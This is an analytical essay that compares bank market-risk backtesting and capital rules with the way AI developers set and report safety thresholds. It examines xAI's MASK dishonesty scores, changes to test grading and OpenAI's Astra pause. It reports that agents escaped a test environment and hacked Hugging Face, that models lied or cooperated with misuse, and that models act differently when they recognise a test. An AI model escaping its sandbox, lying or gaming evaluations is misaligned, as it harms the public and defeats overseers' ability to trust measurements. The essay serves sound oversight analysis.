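Sizova studied the penalties at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019, using hand-collected data on model changes and the banks' other self-reported figures from Mariathasan and colleagues' sample. When banks loosened a model, their capital requirement fell by more than $125 million on average, while the extra capital required for exceptions averaged at least $11 million a quarter. Sizova concludes that the monetary penalty is negligible for most banks.

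The comparison exaggerates the gap. The $11 million is an average over all quarters, but banks faced a penalty in only about 10% of them, so the average in a quarter with a penalty was closer to $110 million, not far below the saving. The saving also comes from changes that banks disclosed, many of which may have been real improvements.

Sizova also estimated that one more exception in the past year made a bank 10 percentage points less likely to change its model and 4 points less likely to tighten it. These estimates are fragile. To separate cause from effect, Sizova used only the variation in exceptions predicted by supervisors' legal powers combined with stock market volatility. This works only if powerful supervisors affect model changes in turbulent times solely through exceptions, but supervisors also approve those changes. In Sizova's 2021 draft of the paper, which covers a slightly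 different set of banks and years, exceptions made banks slightly more likely to tighten their models.

Another test uses the new market-risk rules that US banks faced from 2013. Relative to the other banks, the six US banks then had about 50% more exceptions and reported about 35% less risk. Sizova takes this as a sign that the rules' extra complexity made misreporting easier. But the rules also stopped banks from counting fees in their results, which should produce more exceptions even if no bank changes its model. US banks were also cutting back speculative trading in those years, so part of the fall in reported risk was probably real.

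The data offer some support for supervision, since banks in countries with more supervisors per bank had fewer exceptions after a model change. The arithmetic is stronger evidence than these regressions that the multiplier is too weak.

### Taking the model away from one desk

Under the newer Basel rules, a trading desk can no longer use its own model to calculate capital if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year to its 99% VaR, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. The bank must then calculate the desk's capital requirement with the standardised approach, a formula whose risk weights regulators fix in advance. A missing VaR or profit figure counts as an exception, so a desk cannot improve its record by losing data.

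In ordinary markets, an honest desk almost never fails this test by chance, but most desks that understate risk modestly also pass. With normal returns, a desk that understates by 20% has about a 5% chance of failing. The chance rises to about 50% for a 30% understatement and 97% for a 40% understatement. The pair trader who exploited a wrong correlation and whose losses exceeded VaR on 5% of days would fail about half the time.

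Whether the threat of losing its model deters a desk depends on how much more capital the formula requires. If the formula's figure is close to the model's, losing the model is hardly a penalty. Suppose the formula requires $40 million for the share portfolio, which is $17.9 million more than an accurate model. For a desk that understates by 20%, the expected cost of failing is about $1 million of extra capital, well below the $4.4 million saving. At 30%, the expected cost is more than $9 million and the saving is $6.6 million. The threat therefore deters large understatements, which the multiplier does not, but it does not deter small ones.

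Desks must also pass a profit-attribution test. It compares two daily profit figures for the same unchanged positions, one from the system that produces the desk's official results and one from the risk model. If the model leaves out something that moves prices, the two will drift apart. The Basel Committee sets two measures, each over 250 days:

- The rank correlation shows whether the good and bad days come in the same order. It must be above 0.80 for a green result, and below 0.70 is red.
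- The distribution gap compares, at every level of profit, the share of days on which each series fell at or below it. The largest difference must be under 0.09 for green, and above 0.12 is red.

A desk with a red result moves to the standardised approach. Results between green and red bring a capital surcharge.

These thresholds are generous. Suppose the risk model captures only 80% of every gain and loss. The days still rank in the same order, so the correlation is perfect, and if profits are normally distributed, the gap is about 0.05. The desk gets a green result, and it would probably still get one at 70%.

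The test also misses the simplest understatement, which is to enter too low a volatility. A desk that enters 0.8% instead of 1% passes perfectly because both profit figures use the actual price moves, so only its exceptions can reveal the understatement. The test would also miss traders who overprice their own positions, as traders did at National Australia Bank, if the false prices reach both systems.

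### Giving the bank fewer choices

A regulator can also narrow the range of risk figures that a bank can defend. Under the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the capital requirement depends on expected shortfall during a year of stress. The bank has to use the worst year for its current portfolio from a period starting no later than 2007, so it can't pick a calm period, as it could with the one-year VaR in the earlier example.

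The rules also limit what a bank can gain by understating correlations. The bank calculates its expected shortfall once with its own estimates of the correlations between broad types of risk and once by adding the figures for each type, then takes the average. For independent risks of 3 and 4, as in the earlier example of two desks, the results are 5 and 7, so the requirement uses 6. A bank that claims the risks are independent when they move together therefore lowers the figure by 1, instead of the 2 that would be possible if only its own estimates counted.

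For risks with too little price data to model, the bank must propose a stress scenario that its supervisor accepts. If it cannot, it must use the largest possible loss, so the bank bears the cost of poor evidence.

The exceptions test a VaR based on the latest year, but the capital figure depends on estimated losses in a crisis. A model can forecast ordinary days well and still badly misjudge those losses, and exceptions in a calm year would not reveal the error. Supervisors have to approve the shorter list of risks that banks use for the stress calculation, but they make that judgement in advance, and no later count checks it.

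### Floors and leverage ratios

A floor limits how much a bank can save by using its own model. The Basel output floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standardised approaches give. Suppose a similar floor applied to the share portfolio. If the standardised formula gave $28 million, the floor would be $20.3 million. It would not affect the honest bank, which is at $22.1 million, and no understatement could save more than $1.8 million, whether the bank understated its VaR by 10% or by 90%.

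If the formula gave $40 million, the floor would be $29 million and would bind the honest bank too. Reporting a low VaR would then not reduce a bank's capital requirement, but neither would cutting real risk in a way the formula ignores. In practice the floor applies to the whole bank, so a desk's understatement can still reduce required capital if the rest of the bank keeps the total above the floor.

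Blum (2008), in *Why "Basel II" May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, argues that a capital requirement that does not depend on reported risk can make banks report their risk more honestly. In a simplified example, a bank with $100 billion of assets needs $5 billion of capital if it reports honestly and $2 billion if it claims to be safe. Capital costs 10% a year more than deposits. Supervisors catch a lie 10% of the time and can take no more than the bank's capital.

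| | Capital if the bank lies | Yearly saving from lying | Expected loss from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage ratio | $2 billion | $300 million | $200 million |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | $3 billion | $200 million | $300 million |

The leverage ratio reduces what the bank saves by understating its risk and gives it more to lose, so honest reporting becomes the better choice. This works without anyone measuring risk, but the leverage requirement has to be high enough, and in this example a 2% requirement would change nothing.

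The standard objection to crude measures is that they encourage banks to hold riskier assets. Suppose a bank's true risk-based capital requirement is $2 billion, but its leverage requirement is $3 billion. It can add risk until the first requirement rises by $1 billion without needing more capital. If government bonds carry no risk-based charge and corporate bonds carry 8%, it can replace $12.5 billion of its government bonds with corporate bonds. It probably will, since corporate bonds earn more. A standardised formula has a milder version of this problem, because traders who can no longer exploit the model's mistakes can look for assets whose risk the formula underrates.

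Banks have made this argument about the current US plans. *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade group, calls the March 2026 proposal a constructive step but says parts of it are still poorly aligned with economic risk. The objection is sound when a crude measure is used alone. When both requirements apply, however, the bank in the example has to stop at $12.5 billion, because beyond that point its risk-based requirement takes over. It also already holds 50% more capital than its risk-based requirement. The distortion is greatest at the safest banks, which is better than having it greatest at banks that are short of capital and tempted to misreport.

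A supervisor who wants honest figures has reason to keep both a risk-based capital requirement and a cruder leverage ratio, with the leverage requirement set below the capital an honest bank normally needs under the risk-based rule. The leverage ratio also has to use averages over the reporting period, or banks will temporarily shrink their balance sheets for the reporting date.

### Market-risk models in December 2026

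The United States has not yet adopted most of these newer controls. Three agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026, after a backlash against a 2023 version. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), expected shortfall would replace VaR in model-based capital, and a standardised approach would serve as a "credible fallback". The market-risk rules would cover the largest banks and any other bank whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or equals at least 10% of its assets. The dollar threshold is currently $1 billion, so the rules would no longer cover some smaller trading banks.

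Under the proposal, banks would have to decide for each trading desk whether a model is worth the effort of getting it approved. Market-risk-weighted assets would rise by about 20%, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Although trading would need more capital, banks' main capital requirement would fall by 2.4% overall, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

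Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the package, and Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) described a final rule as likely before the end of the year. At the start of December, the Federal Reserve had still not voted on the final rule.

The EU and the UK are introducing the Basel III rules at different speeds (Grant Thornton, *The Tower of Basel III*). The EU already applies an output floor, which began at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, but it has postponed the new market-risk regime. In July 2025 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed starting most of its Basel rules in January 2027 and the new internal-model rules for market risk a year later.

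For now, the old multiplier of 3 to 4 still applies to most model-based trading capital in the United States and the European Union. If risk managers are right that few desks will apply to use models under the new regime, the formula will eventually matter more than the penalties. Most desks would then save no capital by understating VaR, but doing so could still keep them within their internal limits, where no Basel multiplier applies.

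## Applying the same checks to AI risk indicators

AI developers also test their own products, and a reassuring result can make them money by letting them release a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve developers had published frameworks linking test results to such decisions. AI developers mostly choose the test, run it and set the threshold themselves, whereas a bank's supervisor sets the multiplier and counts the exceptions.

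### Three kinds of limit

xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, chose a number. In August 2025 it made release conditional on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test with 1,000 questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The tester gives the model a scenario in which a false answer would be useful.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model treats as true.
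3. The tester counts a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, so a model with inconsistent neutral answers gets a lower rate. If a model has a settled answer on only 80% of the questions and lies on 60% of those, its rate is 48% and it passes.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being "critical". In August 2026 it tested Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that the company "cannot rule out" a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It then expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

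Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a written argument about the overall risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company rated a similar risk as low, one step higher. The 186-page report with that later rating also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

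### Comparing forecasts with later incidents

A supervisor can backtest VaR because an accurate model produces two or three exceptions a year. Catastrophes are far too rare for the same test. California law, as xAI (2025) quotes it in its December framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

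Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. Ten years without an incident would be 99% likely at the developer's rate and 90% likely at the true rate, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from a clean record. At the true rate, an outsider would have to watch for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing an incident.

A developer can forecast smaller incidents instead, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) using access that nobody gave it. A forecast of one incident per million tasks implies about 20 in 20 million tasks, give or take 4 or 5. Seeing 40 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. But nobody knows how many small incidents to expect for each catastrophe, so even an accurate forecast of the small ones leaves the larger risk uncertain.

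The count also depends on the developer's own monitoring. If its monitors catch only half of the 40 incidents, it records 20 and the forecast looks perfect, even if the developer is honest. National Australia Bank's traders benefited from a similar weakness, because the bank calculated both the risk and the losses from records the traders had falsified.

In 2026, agents created by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. An outsider could use this incident to backtest OpenAI's risk forecasts only if they knew what probability OpenAI had given such an event beforehand. The incident would be strong evidence against a forecast of 1 in 1,000 but hardly any evidence against a forecast of 1 in 5.

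### Choosing how to run the test

A developer can get several defensible scores from one model, much as a trading desk can get several VaR figures from one portfolio. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives four dishonesty rates for the same model. The measurements differ in whether the model reasons step by step before answering and whether its standing instructions tell it to be truthful.

| Grok 4 Fast on MASK | As released | With an added instruction to be truthful |
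|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

Two of the four figures are below xAI's limit of 50%. A company that wanted the lowest figure could have led with 21%. xAI put 47% and 63% in its main results because the product it released did not include the extra instruction, and an honest tester should choose the results that match the released product.

The 21% also deserves some caution. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that honesty improved by about 12% when models were told to "always be honest". xAI's instruction went further and told the model what to do if asked to present incorrect information, which is close to a description of the test. The instruction may therefore lower the score more than it lowers dishonesty elsewhere.

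For dangerous abilities, the number of tries matters more. If a model completes a cyberattack on 10% of its attempts, it has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A real attacker can usually try again, so a single-try score understates the danger. Scores also understate the danger if testers leave safeguards on, allow too little time or withhold useful tools. xAI removes its safeguards when it measures dangerous abilities, and it tested its coding model with tools because it expected them to raise the scores.

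xAI has published different scores for Grok 4 on the same virology troubleshooting test. In August 2025 it reported that the model answered 60% of questions correctly when developers connected to it directly, and 71% in the version on its website. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 55% for Grok 4. All three scores are well above the roughly 22% that human experts score, but if the limit were 58%, Grok 4 would be within it only by the 2026 figure.

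The choice of comparison can also matter. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on 40 hacking challenges, and the model solved 53%, with a sampling error of about 8 percentage points. The company concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk because it was no more capable than other leading models. By that standard, every developer could report no substantial increase in risk while all their models became more dangerous together.

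### xAI's scores just under its limit

The table follows xAI's dishonesty scores up to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.)

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| August 26, 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| September 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
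| November 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| April 7, 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK with new grading |
| August 12, 2026, revised August 17 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK with new grading |

Of the 2025 scores for models as released, three fall between 45% and 50% and none between 50% and 55%. A gap like this in a histogram of thousands of desk-days would justify an investigation, but with only three scores it would happen by chance 1 time in 8 if each score were equally likely to land on either side of 50%. Two of the three scores also come from the same model, which further weakens the evidence.

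There are also innocent ways to end up just under a limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced the rate at which it lied. A developer that keeps training until a model passes and then releases it will publish scores just under the limit, like a desk that sells shares until it is back within its VaR limit. xAI may also have picked a round number that its current model already met, since it published the limit on the same day as Grok 4's 43%. Choosing the limit that way would make it undemanding without making any score false.

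Chance could also put a model's score below the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If its developer could draw three fresh sets of questions and publish only the lowest score, the chance would rise to 58%. Evidence of strategic understatement could include an unpublished higher score for the released version, or training on the test's questions. xAI's model cards contain no such evidence.

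xAI's model cards contain three scores above the limit, for two models. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, six days after publishing its framework. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI explains that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. That may be sensible, but xAI had stated the limit without an exception for coding models. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning was also over the limit, even when instructed to be truthful. Neither card mentions the limit. Because xAI disclosed the scores, these breaches are more like the ones that National Australia Bank's managers saw and ignored than like an understated VaR.

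The later scores are hard to compare with the early ones because SpaceXAI no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. This is a reasonable correction, since an actor reading a line is not lying. But the score fell from 49% for Grok 4.1 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, and outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. SpaceXAI could show this by grading the same answers under both the old and new rules and publishing both results. The same kind of test would have caught JPMorgan's new VaR model.

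The old limit had already been removed, so the new grading did not help any model pass it. The framework that took effect on June 30 gives no numerical limits and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence (xAI, 2026). Grok 4.5 came out the following month, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the dishonesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reports that the model is below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, but the public framework does not give those thresholds either.

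xAI has also corrected some of its own mistakes. In November 2025 it disclosed that earlier tests of whether its models answered harmful requests had used only the English prompts, although the test covered six languages. The earlier cards had reported rates of about zero, and Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests in all six languages. The models differ, so the error may not explain the whole rise. In August 2026 SpaceXAI corrected the MASK results for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing them, without giving the original figure. Both corrections count in the company's favour. But as with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, an error that produces a reassuring number gives nobody an urgent reason to look for it.

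### Testing after release

A model's release is like a bank's reporting date, because the developer knows the date in advance and can prepare one version of the model for it. After release, customers write their own instructions and the developer adds tools or changes settings. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of scenarios where it worked as an agent, and in 32% when testers also overrode its standing instructions. A release score based on the standing instructions would be a poor guide to how the model behaves for a customer who changes them.

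xAI also released Grok 4.20 in a version where several agents work together, but gave no dishonesty rate for it. The company explains that MASK has to replace the standing instructions, which interferes with how the agents divide their work. This is a plausible technical reason, but it leaves a released product without a score. Under the newer Basel rules, by contrast, a missing VaR counts as an exception.

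Measuring on more days, the remedy that works for bank balance sheets, should also work here. A developer could run the same tests on randomly chosen days, using whatever version customers have at the time. In its current framework, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It says it may also run smaller evaluations after events such as an update or a serious incident, but does not commit to them. A yearly check helps, but models and their settings can change many times in a year.

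Some risks arise before release, when a developer's own staff use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, before anyone uses it internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. This is closer to a daily average than a release test is, but companies can still prepare if they know the month in advance.

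### When a bad result stops the work

A rule that halts work at a threshold resembles a stop-loss limit, and it can create the same temptation to underreport risk just before the threshold. A developer that pauses loses time to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

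OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident in steps. It stopped certain training for two weeks, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of these runs on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. When a response has smaller steps, there is less to gain from scoring just under the threshold for any one of them. Tying the restart to requirements also avoids the weakness of a stop that resets on a known date.

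The phrase "cannot rule out" also matters because it requires a developer to act unless its tests show that a dangerous ability is absent, so a weak test slows the developer down. If the developer had to act only once tests showed that the ability was present, it would benefit from a weak test. The Basel rules follow the first principle by requiring banks to assume the largest possible loss for risks they cannot model.

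OpenAI's pause over Astra shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay because of its own test. But this is a single case, and outsiders learn about test results that stop work more easily than about borderline results that don't.

### What an outside review can add

An outside reviewer can examine more than a published score. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. Clearly presented evidence can still come from methods that would miss a higher risk, much as a VaR model with no exceptions in a calm year can fail when volatility rises.

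Anthropic also sent a revised version of the report, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions. Keeping both lets a reader see what changed after the outside review.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks measure very different positions in the same unit, dollars of possible loss, so a supervisor can add up the losses, compare the total with capital, and multiply it if it proves too low. AI risk has no common unit. A regulator cannot meaningfully add a dishonesty rate of 49% to a hacking score of 53%, and developers hold no equivalent of capital that a regulator could require them to increase by a fifth.

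AI risk indicators are also much less closely tied to the harm than VaR is. A VaR that is 20% too low understates potential trading losses, which are what the bank wants to measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The objection seems largely right. A model that lies to please a user in a test may be harmless, and a dangerous one could pass by answering such questions honestly. A low rate of lying on the test is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high rate is still a reason to look further.

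The third difference is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a share portfolio's price does not change because a risk manager is looking at it. Suppose a model lies in 60% of ordinary conversations and 10% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 3 tests in 10, its measured rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The developer reports this measurement honestly, but the model passes a 50% limit that it should fail.

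xAI acknowledged this possibility in its 2025 frameworks. In its audits of Grok 4.20, the model stated that it might be in a test in 9% of cases, about the same as for earlier models. The company notes that the model could also have recognised tests without saying so. Testers can compare behaviour in the cases where the model mentions a test with the rest, make the scenarios more realistic, and check the results against real use. None of these methods reveals how often a model recognises a test silently.

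### A fixed number or a judgement

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that outsiders can see when a developer crosses it. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask xAI for an explanation. Under the company's current framework, an outsider can disagree with the overall judgement but cannot point to a broken rule. A threshold set in advance is also harder to dismiss just before a release.

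Expert judgement works better than a strict limit when the number measures the wrong thing. If MASK did count role-play as lying, a strict limit might have blocked an honest model, and it would have let through a dangerous model that scored 49%. Goodhart's law is another reason to doubt a strict limit, because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test. One good score is less likely to satisfy experts who weigh several kinds of evidence. But when those experts work for the developer, they face the same commercial pressure as the managers who want to release the model.

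A fixed number is therefore more useful as a trigger for outside review than as a pass mark. If a score crosses the threshold, or comes within sampling error of it, the developer would have to wait until an independent reviewer has seen the full evidence. A score well short of the threshold would not be enough to show that the risk is low. The developer would also publish any change to the test or threshold before using it, along with results for the same model under both the old and new versions. These steps would take time, and they depend on reviewers who are able to publish unwelcome conclusions.

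### Reporting and audit duties

Governments have begun to require parts of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

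A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster).

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, among other ways. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. xAI uses the code's risk categories in its current framework.

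Outsiders could compare developers' forecasts with incident reports, though any one company may have too few serious incidents for the count to be meaningful. Audits could help more, depending on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company that publishes no thresholds will pass more easily than one that sets a numerical threshold and sometimes misses it.
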